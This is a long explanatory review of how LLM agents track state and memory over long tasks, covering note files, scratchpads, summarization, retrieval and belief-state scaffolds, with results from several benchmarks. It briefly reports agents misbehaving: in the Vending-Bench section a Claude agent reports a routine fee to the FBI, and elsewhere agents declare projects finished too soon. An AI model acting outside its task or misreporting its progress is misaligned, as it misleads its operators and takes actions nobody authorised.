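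They also found that success collapsed when the scaffold removed the model's earlier reasoning from the history. Moving the same text from the model's reasoning channel into its ordinary replies did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 steps. In the running-sum results, by contrast, deleting old turns helped, and thinking models did well without their earlier reasoning. Clearing the history evidently doesn't always help, and what a scaffold can safely delete depends on the task and on how the model was trained.

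The swapping puzzles of Guo and colleagues show what a rising error rate does to the horizon. Their twelve models fell to 50% accuracy at depths of 19 to 31 swaps, where depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves the puzzle. They described GPT-4o's results with an error rate that starts at 2% per step and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each further step:

*P*(no error in *m* steps) ≈ exp(−0.02*m* − 0.0005*m*²)

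A constant error rate of 2% per step would put the 50% horizon at about 35 steps. Because the error rate grows, the 50% horizon is 22 steps, and the 95% horizon is between two and three. These error rates come from a curve fitted to the overall results, not from a check of each step.

It is also hard to say how much of the failure was due to state tracking, because the models had to find the right swaps as well as keep track of the row. Giving the models a program that solves such puzzles exactly raised accuracy on the deeper ones from 17–42% to 76–94%. But the program did both the searching and the tracking, so the gain doesn't show how much a better record of the row would have helped. A lack of storage space seems unlikely to be the cause, since the order of 16 items takes only about 44 bits to write down, far below the researchers' estimate of what a model's attention can carry.

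In realistic work, errors that spread seem to matter more than forgetting. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which classifies agents' mistakes in long data analyses, attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's to problems specific to long tasks. The largest group was cascades, in which a wrong intermediate result spoils later ones. Agents also often chose or restored the wrong version of the analysis, and less often failed to recall earlier information. A tool that only retrieves old records would leave most of these errors in place, and might retrieve the wrong result that started a cascade.

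Very recent models still do much worse on long tasks than on short ones. In the simulated scientific investigations of *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a strong model solved at least 7 of 8 single questions even with extra hidden structure, but only 8 of 14 investigations with eight stages. The benchmark's oracle solved 13 of those 14. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests writing code for 3D simulations, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Both tasks mix planning, memory and execution, so these results don't show which limit is responsible.

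### What one pass can compute

Some of the difficulty with state tracking has a theoretical explanation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can work on many words at once, but the layers run one after another. A single pass therefore allows only a fixed number of successive operations, however long the input is.

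This is enough for some long problems, such as adding up a list, where different parts of the work can happen at the same time. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in theory learn to add a long list in one pass, so their single-turn test may not stay hard.

They therefore also tried chains of 2×2 matrices, grids of four numbers whose product depends on their order. Part of this work can also be done in parallel, by multiplying neighbouring pairs and then the results, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the chain. Most theorists believe that no fixed number of rounds is enough for every length. Much work in complexity theory supports this, but it hasn't been proven.

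Without written reasoning, even the largest models in the test could not multiply two matrices. The theory doesn't explain that failure, since multiplying two matrices takes only a few operations. The cause must be what the models have learned to do in one pass, which can be far less than their design permits.

Writing out steps helps a model because it spreads the work over many passes. Each intermediate result the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, which can start from that result instead of from the beginning. A model that writes 100 intermediate results can perform roughly 100 times as many operations in succession. This fits the results of *WMIP*, where models did much better on short problems once they had room to write out their steps. A bare model that reasons in writing is already using its context window as a scratchpad.

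But the window is finite, and some computations need more working space than any fixed window provides. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Dale Schuurmans proved in 2023 that external memory removes this limit in principle. He connected an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory without changing the model's weights. A simple program repeatedly fetches a prompt from the memory, gives it to the model and stores the result. He showed that this combination can reproduce every step of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any algorithm if it has enough time and memory.

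His proof concerns what the combination can compute if every step goes right. He ensured that each step would go right by designing the prompts so that the model only has to respond correctly to a small, fixed set, and he could check each response. An agent that handles a customer's order or repairs a program constantly encounters prompts that nobody has checked. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't recover from errors, its chance of completing 10,000 steps is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, however large its memory is.

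In Schuurmans's construction, the surrounding program also determines what goes into the memory and when it is read back. An agent that keeps its own notes has to make those decisions itself, and each one is another step that can go wrong.

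## Does keeping notes relieve the model's memory?

A file keeps its text unchanged however long a job runs. But notes make up for forgetting only if the agent writes down the right information and looks at it when it matters, and both depend on the model.

Reading a note file is a tool call like any other, and the note has no effect on what the model does until the tool returns the file's contents. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, for example, a Claude model outputs a command such as "view" with the path of a file in a memory folder, and receives the contents as a tool result.

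### What has to go right for one note

Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer with the water bottle and the pet bed, wants whichever of her two requests saves her more money if she can't have both. Suppose the conversation runs on for so long that the scaffold drops the message in which she said this. A note can still save the situation, but only if five things happen:

1. The agent judges, when it reads the message, that the condition will matter later.
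2. It writes the condition down accurately. "Wants a return and an exchange" is true but leaves out the part that decides the case.
3. It keeps the note current. If Davis decides that she would rather have the new chair whatever it costs, the old note becomes worse than none.
4. It reads the note before it processes either request, because the shop won't allow the other one afterwards.
5. It acts on what it has read.

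If "write" covers the first two steps, the chance that the fact gets through is

P(write) × P(still correct) × P(read in time) × P(used)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps went right. Take an invented agent that does well at every step, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95. The product is about 0.80, so the agent loses one fact in five. If a job depends on five such facts and the failures are independent, the agent gets all five right only 32% of the time.

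The product has no term for storage because a file on a disk almost never loses its text, so a bigger or faster store wouldn't change the 0.80. Making the agent read its notes every time would raise it to 0.88, and writing the notes perfectly would raise it to 0.84. A note file therefore takes over storage, but the model still has to judge what to write and pay attention to what the file contains.

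This also explains why Serval's automatic reminder worked so well in the ledger experiment. The model had nothing to write, update or look up, so only the last factor was left.

How much a note adds also depends on whether the original information is still in the context window. If the scaffold has dropped Davis's message, the note raises the chance that the model honours her condition from almost nothing to 80%. If the message is still there, the model might honour the condition 85% of the time anyway, and the note gives it another chance. If missing the condition in the message and missing it in the note were independent, the combined chance of success would be 1 − 0.15 × 0.20, or 97%. They probably aren't, since a model that overlooks the condition in one place may overlook it in the other. Writing and reading the note also takes extra computation. Notes should therefore help much more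 when they replace lost history than when they repeat what is still in the context window.

### A scratchpad added to the full history

Khanal and colleagues tested the second kind. Their 396 tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing, and would take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to two hours or more. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. One scaffold was the plain ReAct loop. The other added a tool for saving notes to a scratchpad and inserted the whole scratchpad into the prompt at every turn. The agent therefore didn't need to open the file to see its notes, though it could still fail to write a note or use one.

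The comparison uses partial credit. Each task consists of three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1. In one task, for example, an agent earns 0.25 for finding out why a program queries its database too often, 0.35 for fixing it, and 0.20 each for keeping the data intact and passing the tests. On tasks that take a person more than half an hour, the average scores were:

| Model | Researchers' label | Change | Plain loop | With scratchpad |
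|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | hurts | −0.14 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 24B | hurts | −0.13 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 30B | hurts | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Nemo | hurts | −0.06 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | hurts | −0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | hurts | −0.03 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V3 | neutral | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | neutral | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | neutral | −0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
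| MiniMax M2.5 | neutral | −0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that the scratchpad made no difference to four models and hurt six. That count is uncertain because they label a change of −0.03 "neutral" for one model and "hurts" for two others. Rounding may explain the inconsistency, but they also report no error margins for the changes. Each average comes from about 594 runs. If individual run scores have a standard deviation of around 0.4, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.02. Chance could then easily produce a drop of 0.03, but not drops of 0.13 and 0.14.

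The smaller effects were unstable between a 19-task pilot and the full study. With the scratchpad, Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.13 in the pilot but only 0.03 in the full study. Mistral Nemo gained 0.05 in the pilot and lost 0.06 in the full study.

Still, none of the ten models improved. Nine had a measurable change, and all nine scored lower. If the scratchpad made no difference, that would be about as likely as nine tails in a row, or 1 in 512, so this scratchpad probably did some harm in this scaffold. The researchers go much further and advise against using such notes on long tasks without careful tuning. Several features of the experiment weaken its support for that advice.

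Both scaffolds let the agent write files and read them back, so an agent in the plain loop could also keep notes at any time. The plain loop also kept the full history in the context window, so little information would have been lost without the scratchpad. And many of the "long" tasks would take a person a long time but required an agent to remember little. Some document-processing jobs that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls from an agent.

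Keeping notes also used steps and tokens, both of which were limited. Saving a note took a step, and Khanal and colleagues stopped runs at a fixed number of steps (50 in one part of their account and 70 in another). They also limited each run to 120,000 input tokens. If that limit covers all the calls in a run together, as its description suggests, the scratchpad counted against it at every turn, because the scaffold sent it again each time. A 500-token scratchpad sent on 40 turns would use 20,000 tokens, a sixth of the limit.

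The researchers blame this overhead. They add that the harm falls mainly on models of middling ability, which can use a scratchpad but can't handle the overhead. That second claim is hard to reconcile with their results, since Kimi K2.5, which lost the most, is one of the three models they elsewhere call the frontier cluster. The overhead explanation is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the comparison with a larger budget. Testing whether notes can replace memory would also require removing old history from both scaffolds.

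### When the old history really disappears

An earlier experiment, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), set no size limit on the agent's notes. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, finds suppliers by searching the web, orders by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses 25 million tokens, but the model's context holds only the last 30,000 tokens of history. For everything older, the agent has a scratchpad, a table of named entries and a searchable store.

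These agents had good reason to take notes. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models, wrote a long summary every day of what it had sold, what was in stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but it never retrieved any of these summaries. In terms of the chain, P(write) was high and P(read in time) was zero. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped, as written reasoning does.

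They also tested GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of recent history. The agents with more history did worse. That fits the evidence that a model may use a long context badly, but each setting had only five runs, so one lucky run could have changed the order. In the standard setting, just two of the five runs ended with more than the agent started with. The agents that could see only 10,000 tokens used the memory tools no more than those that could see 60,000, whereas a person with a worse memory would normally use a notebook more often.

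Backlund and Petersson infer that memory limits don't cause the failures, because they found almost no correlation (0.17 across nine models) between the day the visible history filled up and the day the agent stopped selling. This is evidence against the explanation that performance falls because the input keeps growing, but it is weaker evidence against the explanation that the agent forgets. An agent starts to lose old messages only once the visible history is full, and for seven of the nine models sales stopped, on average, after that point, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet selling for another 51 days.

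The records of individual runs are better evidence. The typical failure began when an agent received an email with a delivery date, assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, and tried to stock the machine with products that weren't there. The agent then began to act strangely. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The agents remembered the delivery but drew a wrong conclusion from it, and writing "order arrived" in a note file would only have preserved the mistake.

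All of these models are now old, and the benchmark has a successor. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs, which made both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than the leading models had made when Epoch AI wrote its description. The headline score is the final bank balance averaged over five runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent did well because of its notes or its haggling.

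### Note files in deployed agents

Newer models write notes much more readily. When the software company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5, its engineers found that the model used the file system as its memory without being told to. It wrote files with names like SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md, and wrote more as its context window ran out. That is useful behavior for an agent with little room left, and GPT-4o mini failed to do it in Vending-Bench.

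Cognition's engineers hoped that the model's notes would let them remove some of Devin's own memory system. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that performance got worse when they tried, but gives no figures. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and nothing in the notes showed later that they were missing. Occasionally it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Cognition thinks better prompting could improve the notes.

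Details are lost at the first step, when the agent writes its notes, and this failure is probably the hardest to fix. An agent that forgets to open its notes can follow a rule such as "read the file before every change", but there is no equally simple rule for predicting which details it will need three hours later.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) illustrates how this judgement differs between models with two agents that played a Pokémon game with a memory folder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the folder as a transcript of what characters in the game told it. After 14,000 steps, it had 31 files, including two with almost identical facts about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had 10 files sorted into folders. One file contained lessons from its failures, such as how to beat an opponent that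 puts the player's Pokémon to sleep, and which wall it had found to be solid along its whole length.

Opus 4.6 is a far stronger model overall, so better notes can't fully explain the badges. The notes may be better partly because an agent that understands the game knows better what to record. A comparison within one model is more informative. Anthropic reports that a memory folder raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for hard-to-find information. This is compatible with Cognition's report that the same model's notes weren't good enough to run Devin on their own. Cognition replaced a working memory system with the notes, whereas Anthropic compared having a folder with not having one.

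Developers can also leave less to the agent's judgement. In November 2025, Anthropic's engineers described a scaffold for software projects too long for one context window. According to ZenML's summary, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, earlier agents lost their memory between sessions, left features half finished, repeated work or declared the project complete too soon. In the new scaffold, a first agent sets up a list of features, a progress file and a repository that records every change to the code. Agents in later sessions work through the project in small steps and leave the code in a clean state.

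This arrangement strengthens several links. The feature list settles in advance what the agent has to keep track of, and the start of a new session is an obvious time to read the files. The agent can also check its notes against the code by testing whether a feature listed as finished in the progress file works. Conversations with customers rarely allow such a check. Even for software, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* calls consistent progress across several context windows an open problem.

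If good notes depend on good judgement, stronger models should benefit more from them. Anthropic made this claim when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reporting that a persistent note file improved Fable 5's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's. This is a developer's report about its own product in one game, and we can't tell from the ratio alone whether either gain was large.

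### Letting a second model keep the notes

One agent can do the work while another keeps the notes. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe a failure they call behavioral state decay. An agent learns something, such as a requirement or the fact that a command doesn't work, and later acts as if it had never learned it, even though the information may still be in its context window. A bigger memory store can't fix that, so they added a second agent that only remembers information and reminds the first agent of it.

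At every step, this memory agent sees the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes. It first updates the notes, which come in three kinds: stable facts about the task, a record of what the working agent has tried and how it turned out, and a progress report that the working agent never sees. It then either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next prompt or adds nothing. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the database listed an ordinary member. Without reminders, the working agent paid compensation based on the claim. When the memory agent was used, it reminded the working agent to rely on the verified record.

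So the working agent spends no steps on notes and doesn't have to know when to consult them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 43.5% to 45.9%.

These results are less impressive than they look for two reasons. The first is that the test was small. With one attempt at each of 85 tasks, the reminders raised the number Sonnet 4.5 solved from 32 to 39, and the number Opus 4.6 solved from 37 to 39. Each success rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. Wu and colleagues print no error margins for the improvement, which would depend on how many results changed in each direction, since both versions attempted the same tasks. If Sonnet solved seven new tasks with the reminders and failed none it had solved without them, a gap that large would occur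 by chance less than 2% of the time. If it solved twelve new tasks and failed five it had solved before, the chance would be about one in seven. Changes in both directions are likely, because agents' results vary from run to run. Single attempts also can't show whether the agent became more consistent.

The second is that Opus 4.6 ran the memory agent in both cases, so Sonnet 4.5 had not only notes but also a stronger model reading along at every step and commenting on what Sonnet was about to overlook. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, and so had no stronger model helping it, the gain was two tasks.

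Wu and colleagues ran variants that help to separate the notes from the second reader. They used τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench with airline, retail and telecom customers, again with Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent and Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. Converted from percentages to solved tasks, the results are:

| Setup | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | All (278) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
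| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 34 | 56 | 63 | 153 |
| Notes, with reminders when needed | 39 | 65 | 66 | 170 |
| Notes, with a reminder at every step | 36 | 67 | 68 | 171 |
| All notes in view, no reminders | 37 | 60 | 66 | 163 |
| Reminders, but no notes | 31 | 62 | 76 | 169 |

The agent solved 169 tasks with reminders from a model that kept no notes, one fewer than with the full system. So nearly all of the overall gain could come from having Opus 4.6 look over the conversation. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that gives the three domains equal weight, which makes an airline task count more than twice as much as any other. By that measure the full system leads 64.3% to 61.0%, because the notes helped with airline customers, although the version without notes did clearly better with telecom customers. These results are all uncertain, since the same full system solved 172 tasks in the paper's main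 results and 170 in this comparison.

The setup with all the notes in view is most similar to the scratchpad of Khanal and colleagues, which also appeared in full at every turn. That scratchpad did harm, whereas this setup solved ten more tasks than the agent alone. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that the earlier harm came from the scratchpad's overhead or from poor notes, since here a strong model wrote all the notes and the working agent spent no steps on writing.

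A weaker note-keeper did less well. When a Qwen3.5-27B not trained for note-keeping kept the notes for a larger Qwen model on a separate set of command-line tasks, the pair solved 54 tasks, compared with 56 for the larger model alone. After the small model was trained for the job, the pair solved 58. On Terminal-Bench, which was not used in the training, the trained note-keeper raised the larger model's result from 32 tasks to 35. These differences are small but in the expected direction, because handing over the notes only moves the judgement from one model to another.

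Whether notes make models more alike may also depend on who keeps them. In Anthropic's card game, each model kept its own notes and the stronger model gained more, which would widen the gap. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 kept the notes for both working agents, and Opus's five-task lead over Sonnet disappeared. With only two models and 85 tasks, the tie may well be a coincidence. But giving every agent the same strong note-keeper could plausibly weaken the link between a working model's own memory score and its results, whereas a model with a plain note file has to rely on its own judgement, even if that judgement is poor.

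## What do summaries and retrieval preserve, and what do they lose?

An agent that keeps a note file has to decide what to write down. A scaffold can also manage the history, either by shortening it automatically or by storing it where the agent can search it. Suppose the user writes "do not touch the production database", meaning the live one customers use, at step 3 of a long programming job. At step 400, the agent needs to change a table called "orders" and is about to run a command that would change the live copy. Whether it stops depends on what the scaffold has done with the user's instruction.

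### Summarizing and deleting

Context summarization usually starts when the history reaches a set size, say 80% of the context window. The scaffold sends the old messages to a model, which may be the agent's own or a separate one, and asks for a summary. It then replaces those messages with the summary, often leaves the latest few unchanged, and carries on with the job. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) writes the next step as

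(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ~ π(· | τ′ₜ₋₁)

where π is the agent's model, *r* and *a* are its next reasoning and action, and τ′ is the shortened history. The full history τ no longer appears in the formula. If a detail is missing from τ′, the agent has to find it again somewhere else or do without it.

The model writes each summary without access to later steps, so it can drop a detail that step 400 will need. After 100 steps of editing code, it might write "User wants the orders table restructured; tests pass on the local copy", which is accurate and useful but omits the restriction. Or it might weaken the restriction to "be careful with databases". A long job repeats this risk because each new summary absorbs the previous one. If each summary has a 97% chance of keeping the restriction and the job needs eight summaries, the chance that it survives all eight is 0.97⁸, or about 78%. A scaffold can avoid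 this by never summarizing the user's messages, but that protects only information that came from the user.

A simpler method, observation masking, keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but deletes any tool output more than a fixed number of turns old. It doesn't use a second model, so nothing gets paraphrased. The user's sentence from step 3 would still be there at step 400. But if the agent had found the same restriction in a project file, which it reads as a tool output, the restriction would have been lost unless the agent had repeated it in its reasoning.

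Masking also slows the growth of the history but doesn't stop it. If the reasoning and actions it leaves in place take 300 tokens per step, they add up to 120,000 tokens by step 400.

*The Complexity Trap* found that masking old tool outputs is as efficient as using model-written summaries. This makes sense if agents seldom need them again, or can get them back by reopening a file or rerunning a test. The finding is less reassuring for agents that talk to customers, since rerunning a tool won't recover what a customer said an hour ago.

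### Keeping everything and searching it

To set up a retrieval memory, the scaffold first cuts the history into records, for example one per message, and stores them unchanged. It then builds an index. A keyword index lists the records that contain each word. A semantic index uses a model to turn each record into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the agent or the scaffold sends a query, the search scores the records against it, often by the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

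cos(*q*, *r*) = (*q* · *r*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*r*‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The scaffold inserts only the few highest-scoring records into the prompt.

Retrieval can lose the sentence about the production database at each stage. If the user had written "do not touch the production database until the backup has finished", splitting the text in the wrong place would separate the rule from its condition. At step 400, the agent might search for "change column type in orders table", which shares no keywords with the warning. An embedding search is more likely to find it, since both texts concern databases, but hundreds of other records concern the orders table itself and may rank higher.

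The ranking can also keep an old warning out of the prompt. Chen and colleagues describe a well-known design, Generative Agents, that scores records on recency, importance and relevance. Suppose the scaffold scores each of these from 0 to 1 and adds the scores. The warning might get 0 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.5 for relevance, for a total of 1.4. A recent error message about the orders table might get 1.0, 0.3 and 0.9, for a total of 2.2. If there are five such messages and the scaffold inserts the five highest-scoring records, the prompt won't include the warning.

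Adding more records makes this harder. Chen and colleagues report one study in which reliability fell as irrelevant sessions piled up, well before the store was full. In another, seven systems averaged only 27.9% accuracy on questions where several facts competed or later ones replaced earlier ones. If the user lifts the ban at step 200, a search might return the ban, the permission or both, and the agent has to work out which one still applies.

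*Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) describes Scroll, a system that saves every message and tool result word for word in a numbered log. The model writes Python code to search the log, open specific entries and do calculations with them. Only what the code prints enters the prompt, so a tool can return 10,000 rows and the model can read just the three it needs.

When the visible history gets too long, Scroll first replaces finished tool results with pointers to the log. If that isn't enough, it replaces whole stretches of the history with an index of short headlines. The model wrote these headlines as it worked, and each one lists the numbers of the original entries. As the job goes on, Scroll merges older headlines into coarser ones.

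Under Scroll, the agent can always recover the exact wording of the ban if it looks for it. But a keyword search finds only text whose wording the agent can guess. The index is meant to remind the agent of parts of the history it can no longer see, but a headline about step 3 may describe the task and leave out the ban.

### The same model with different ways to manage its history

Lin and colleagues compared four agents on LOCA, a benchmark in which agents use tools to change a simulated environment while the amount of information in it grows. All four ran on the same model, Qwen3.8-Max, with the same tools. The first periodically summarized its history, and the second moved old history into a store that it could search. The third, called CodeAct, used its tools by writing code, so it could keep large results in variables. The fourth was Scroll. The percentages in the results correspond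 to 75 tasks at each size:

| Agent | Solved at 128,000 tokens | Solved at 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 65 (86.7%) | 49 (65.3%) |
| Retrieval | 66 (88.0%) | 50 (66.7%) |
| CodeAct | 67 (89.3%) | 64 (85.3%) |
| Scroll | 67 (89.3%) | 65 (86.7%) |

At the smaller size, the method made almost no difference. At the larger size, summaries and retrieval fell behind by about 15 tasks, which is too much to explain by chance, even with one attempt per task. But CodeAct, which lacks Scroll's log and index, did almost as well as Scroll. Most of the advantage on this benchmark therefore seems to come from keeping bulky tool results out of the prompt in the first place.

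The log matters much more when the questions concern the history itself. On BEAM, a benchmark with conversation histories of up to 10 million tokens, Scroll scored 73.1 out of 100. Lin and colleagues then removed one part at a time, again with Qwen3.8-Max:

| Version | Score on BEAM |
|---|---|
| Full system | 73.1 |
| No index of headlines | 71.3 |
| Searches as ordinary tool calls, without persistent Python | 65.8 |
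| Summaries only, originals discarded | 19.9 |

The summary-only version scored close to zero on questions that needed an exact value from the history. The system had written the summaries before it knew the questions, just as an agent summarizes its history before it knows what later steps will require. But these histories are far longer than those of most agent tasks, so summaries of shorter histories may well lose less.

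Removing the index made little difference overall, but it lowered the score for following the user's preferences from 89.1 to 74.9. The user states a preference once and rarely asks about it directly, much like the rule about the production database. A second benchmark, LongMemEval, shows a similar weakness. When stored conversations increased from about 50 to 500, Scroll's accuracy on preferences fell from 100% to 83.3%, although it still answered every question about a single fact the user had mentioned.

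Having the full record doesn't guarantee a right answer either. On BEAM questions that combine facts from several conversations, Scroll scored 21.9, mostly because the model's searches were too narrow and missed some evidence. On questions that ask for a summary, Scroll scored 70.5, compared with 91.9 for Exabase M-1, which condenses information as it comes in. The two systems used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that summarizing in advance helps with such questions.

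Lin and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from Scroll. Across the six models they tested, scores ranged from 88.8% to 94.8% on LongMemEval and from 22.7% to 86.7% on the larger LOCA tasks. The weaker models could use the interface but made more coding errors or stopped too early. However, this part of the study compares the models only with Scroll, not with a simpler scaffold, so we can't tell how much each one gained.

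### Retrieval from a tree

An ordinary search can return a record that resembles the current situation but belongs to a different job, such as a step from a hotel booking when the agent is booking a flight. *ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by arranging memories in a tree, with broad tasks near the top and details below. The search starts at the root and repeatedly moves down to the branch most similar to the current state, stopping when none is similar enough. The memories are lists of numbers instead of text. A small trained network turns the selected branch into a short prefix, also made of numbers, that goes in front of the model's input.

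A tree keeps unrelated jobs apart, but it can also hide a rule that applies to all of them. If the ban on touching the production database is stored in the branch about project setup, an agent that follows only the branch about the orders table will never see it.

The researchers tested two small models whose own weights stayed fixed under ActiveMem. The success rates on ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, were:

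| Setup | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19.0% | 58.9% |
| MemoryBank (retrieval) | 32.8% | 70.4% |
| ExpeL (retrieval) | 36.2% | 79.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory (retrieval) | 40.5% | 80.3% |
| Model trained with reinforcement learning, no external memory | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| ActiveMem | 73.3% | 95.6% |

The three retrieval systems helped both models about equally, adding 14 to 22 points for the smaller one and 11 to 21 for the larger one. ActiveMem helped the smaller model more, but its memory network was also trained with rewards, and training the models without external memory already produced large gains. Compared with the models trained without memory, ActiveMem added 18 points at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. The smaller model also gained more on six of the other seven benchmarks.

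Some of these gains probably have little to do with remembering a long job. ActiveMem also improved scores on single mathematics and science questions, which have hardly any history to remember. Without the tree, Qwen3-8B's success on ALFWorld fell to 83.3%, and its score on school mathematics fell to 82.5%, below the 89.5% it reached with no memory system. Removing the tree therefore seems to have damaged the rest of the system, so these drops don't show how much better a tree is than a well-made flat memory.

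Another comparison in the same study isolates the effect of history better. Qwen2.5-7B had to answer several research questions in one run. With two questions, results were almost the same whether the scaffold kept the whole history, shortened it or added a retrieval memory. With 16 questions, the model averaged 0.17 exactly correct answers per run with the whole history, 0.40 with a shortened one and 0.73 with retrieval. Even with retrieval, it averaged fewer than one correct answer out of 16, and the runs took about six times as long as with the whole history.

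### Keeping a record of the current state

An agent may have every relevant message and still have to work out what is true now. The theory of decisions under uncertainty has a name for the answer, a belief state:

*b*ₜ(*s*) = P(*s*ₜ = *s* | *h*ₜ)

A belief state gives the probability that the world is in each state *s* at step *t*, given the history *h*. In theory, an agent with the right belief state can decide what to do next without the history.

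In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold called PoS that keeps an approximate belief state in words. It lists the relevant objects, their current states and relationships, what the agent still has to find out, and what it still has to do. After each action, the model proposes an update. A second call checks the update against the evidence and looks for contradictions, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed. The agent then corrects the update.

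PoS also checks whether the agent is getting anywhere. For each kind of unfinished business, it calculates

health = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*)

and uses the lower result. *P* is the share of open items that stayed open throughout the last few steps, *S* is the share of those steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the same situation came back. If three of four items stayed open, four of five steps brought no progress and *R* is lower than *S*, health is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.4. When health falls to a set threshold, the scaffold adds an instruction that steers the agent away from what it has been repeating.

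This scaffold could keep "production database: off limits" in the model's context at every step. The agent would still have to recognize at step 3 that the rule belongs in the record, as it would with a note file.

Luo and colleagues ran three models on ALFWorld, LOCA, RCA-100 (finding the causes of software failures) and ClinDiag (medical diagnosis). They compared PoS with the full raw history and with several ways of shortening it, including ACON, which compresses the history once it gets too long. The success rates in per cent were:

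| Model | History | ALFWorld | LOCA | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | raw | 62.7 | 43.6 | 24.3 | 38.9 |
| | compressed | 66.4 | 49.9 | 27.2 | 39.7 |
| | belief state | 88.8 | 56.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| Kimi K3 | raw | 81.3 | 69.7 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| | compressed | 81.3 | 70.9 | 40.8 | 38.6 |
| | belief state | 94.0 | 74.3 | 51.5 | 54.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | raw | 93.3 | 62.9 | 32.0 | 46.9 |
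| | compressed | 94.8 | 65.9 | 34.0 | 46.2 |
| | belief state | 97.0 | 70.9 | 49.5 | 52.2 |

Compression usually helped a little, but it lowered Kimi K3's score on medical diagnosis by more than 10 points. Another method, PACE, which keeps more or less detail depending on what it predicts the next step will need, scored 25 to 28 points below the raw history on LOCA with all three models. Luo and colleagues suggest that modern models handle long histories well enough that the information lost in shortening them can outweigh the benefit. But compression became more useful as the LOCA tasks grew longer.

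The belief state had the best score in every column. Qwen3.7-Plus, the weakest of the three models when given the raw history, gained the most on ALFWorld, LOCA and, by a small margin, ClinDiag. GLM-5.3 gained the most on RCA-100. On ALFWorld, the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 31 points to 8, partly because GLM-5.3 had little room to improve. But the models' ranking did not change on any of the four benchmarks.

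Writing down the current state doesn't seem to be enough without the consistency check. On LOCA, the belief state alone scored about the same as the raw history. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 44.6% with the belief state and 43.6% with the raw history, while the other two models scored slightly lower with the belief state. The checks also use many tokens. On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as the agent with the raw history. With that many tokens, an agent could have made five attempts and compared the answers, which would be a stronger baseline than a single attempt.

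### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent must work out the rules by playing. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need, so an agent that forgets a rule and has to rediscover it loses points even if it finishes the game. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the best score for OpenAI's newest model was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

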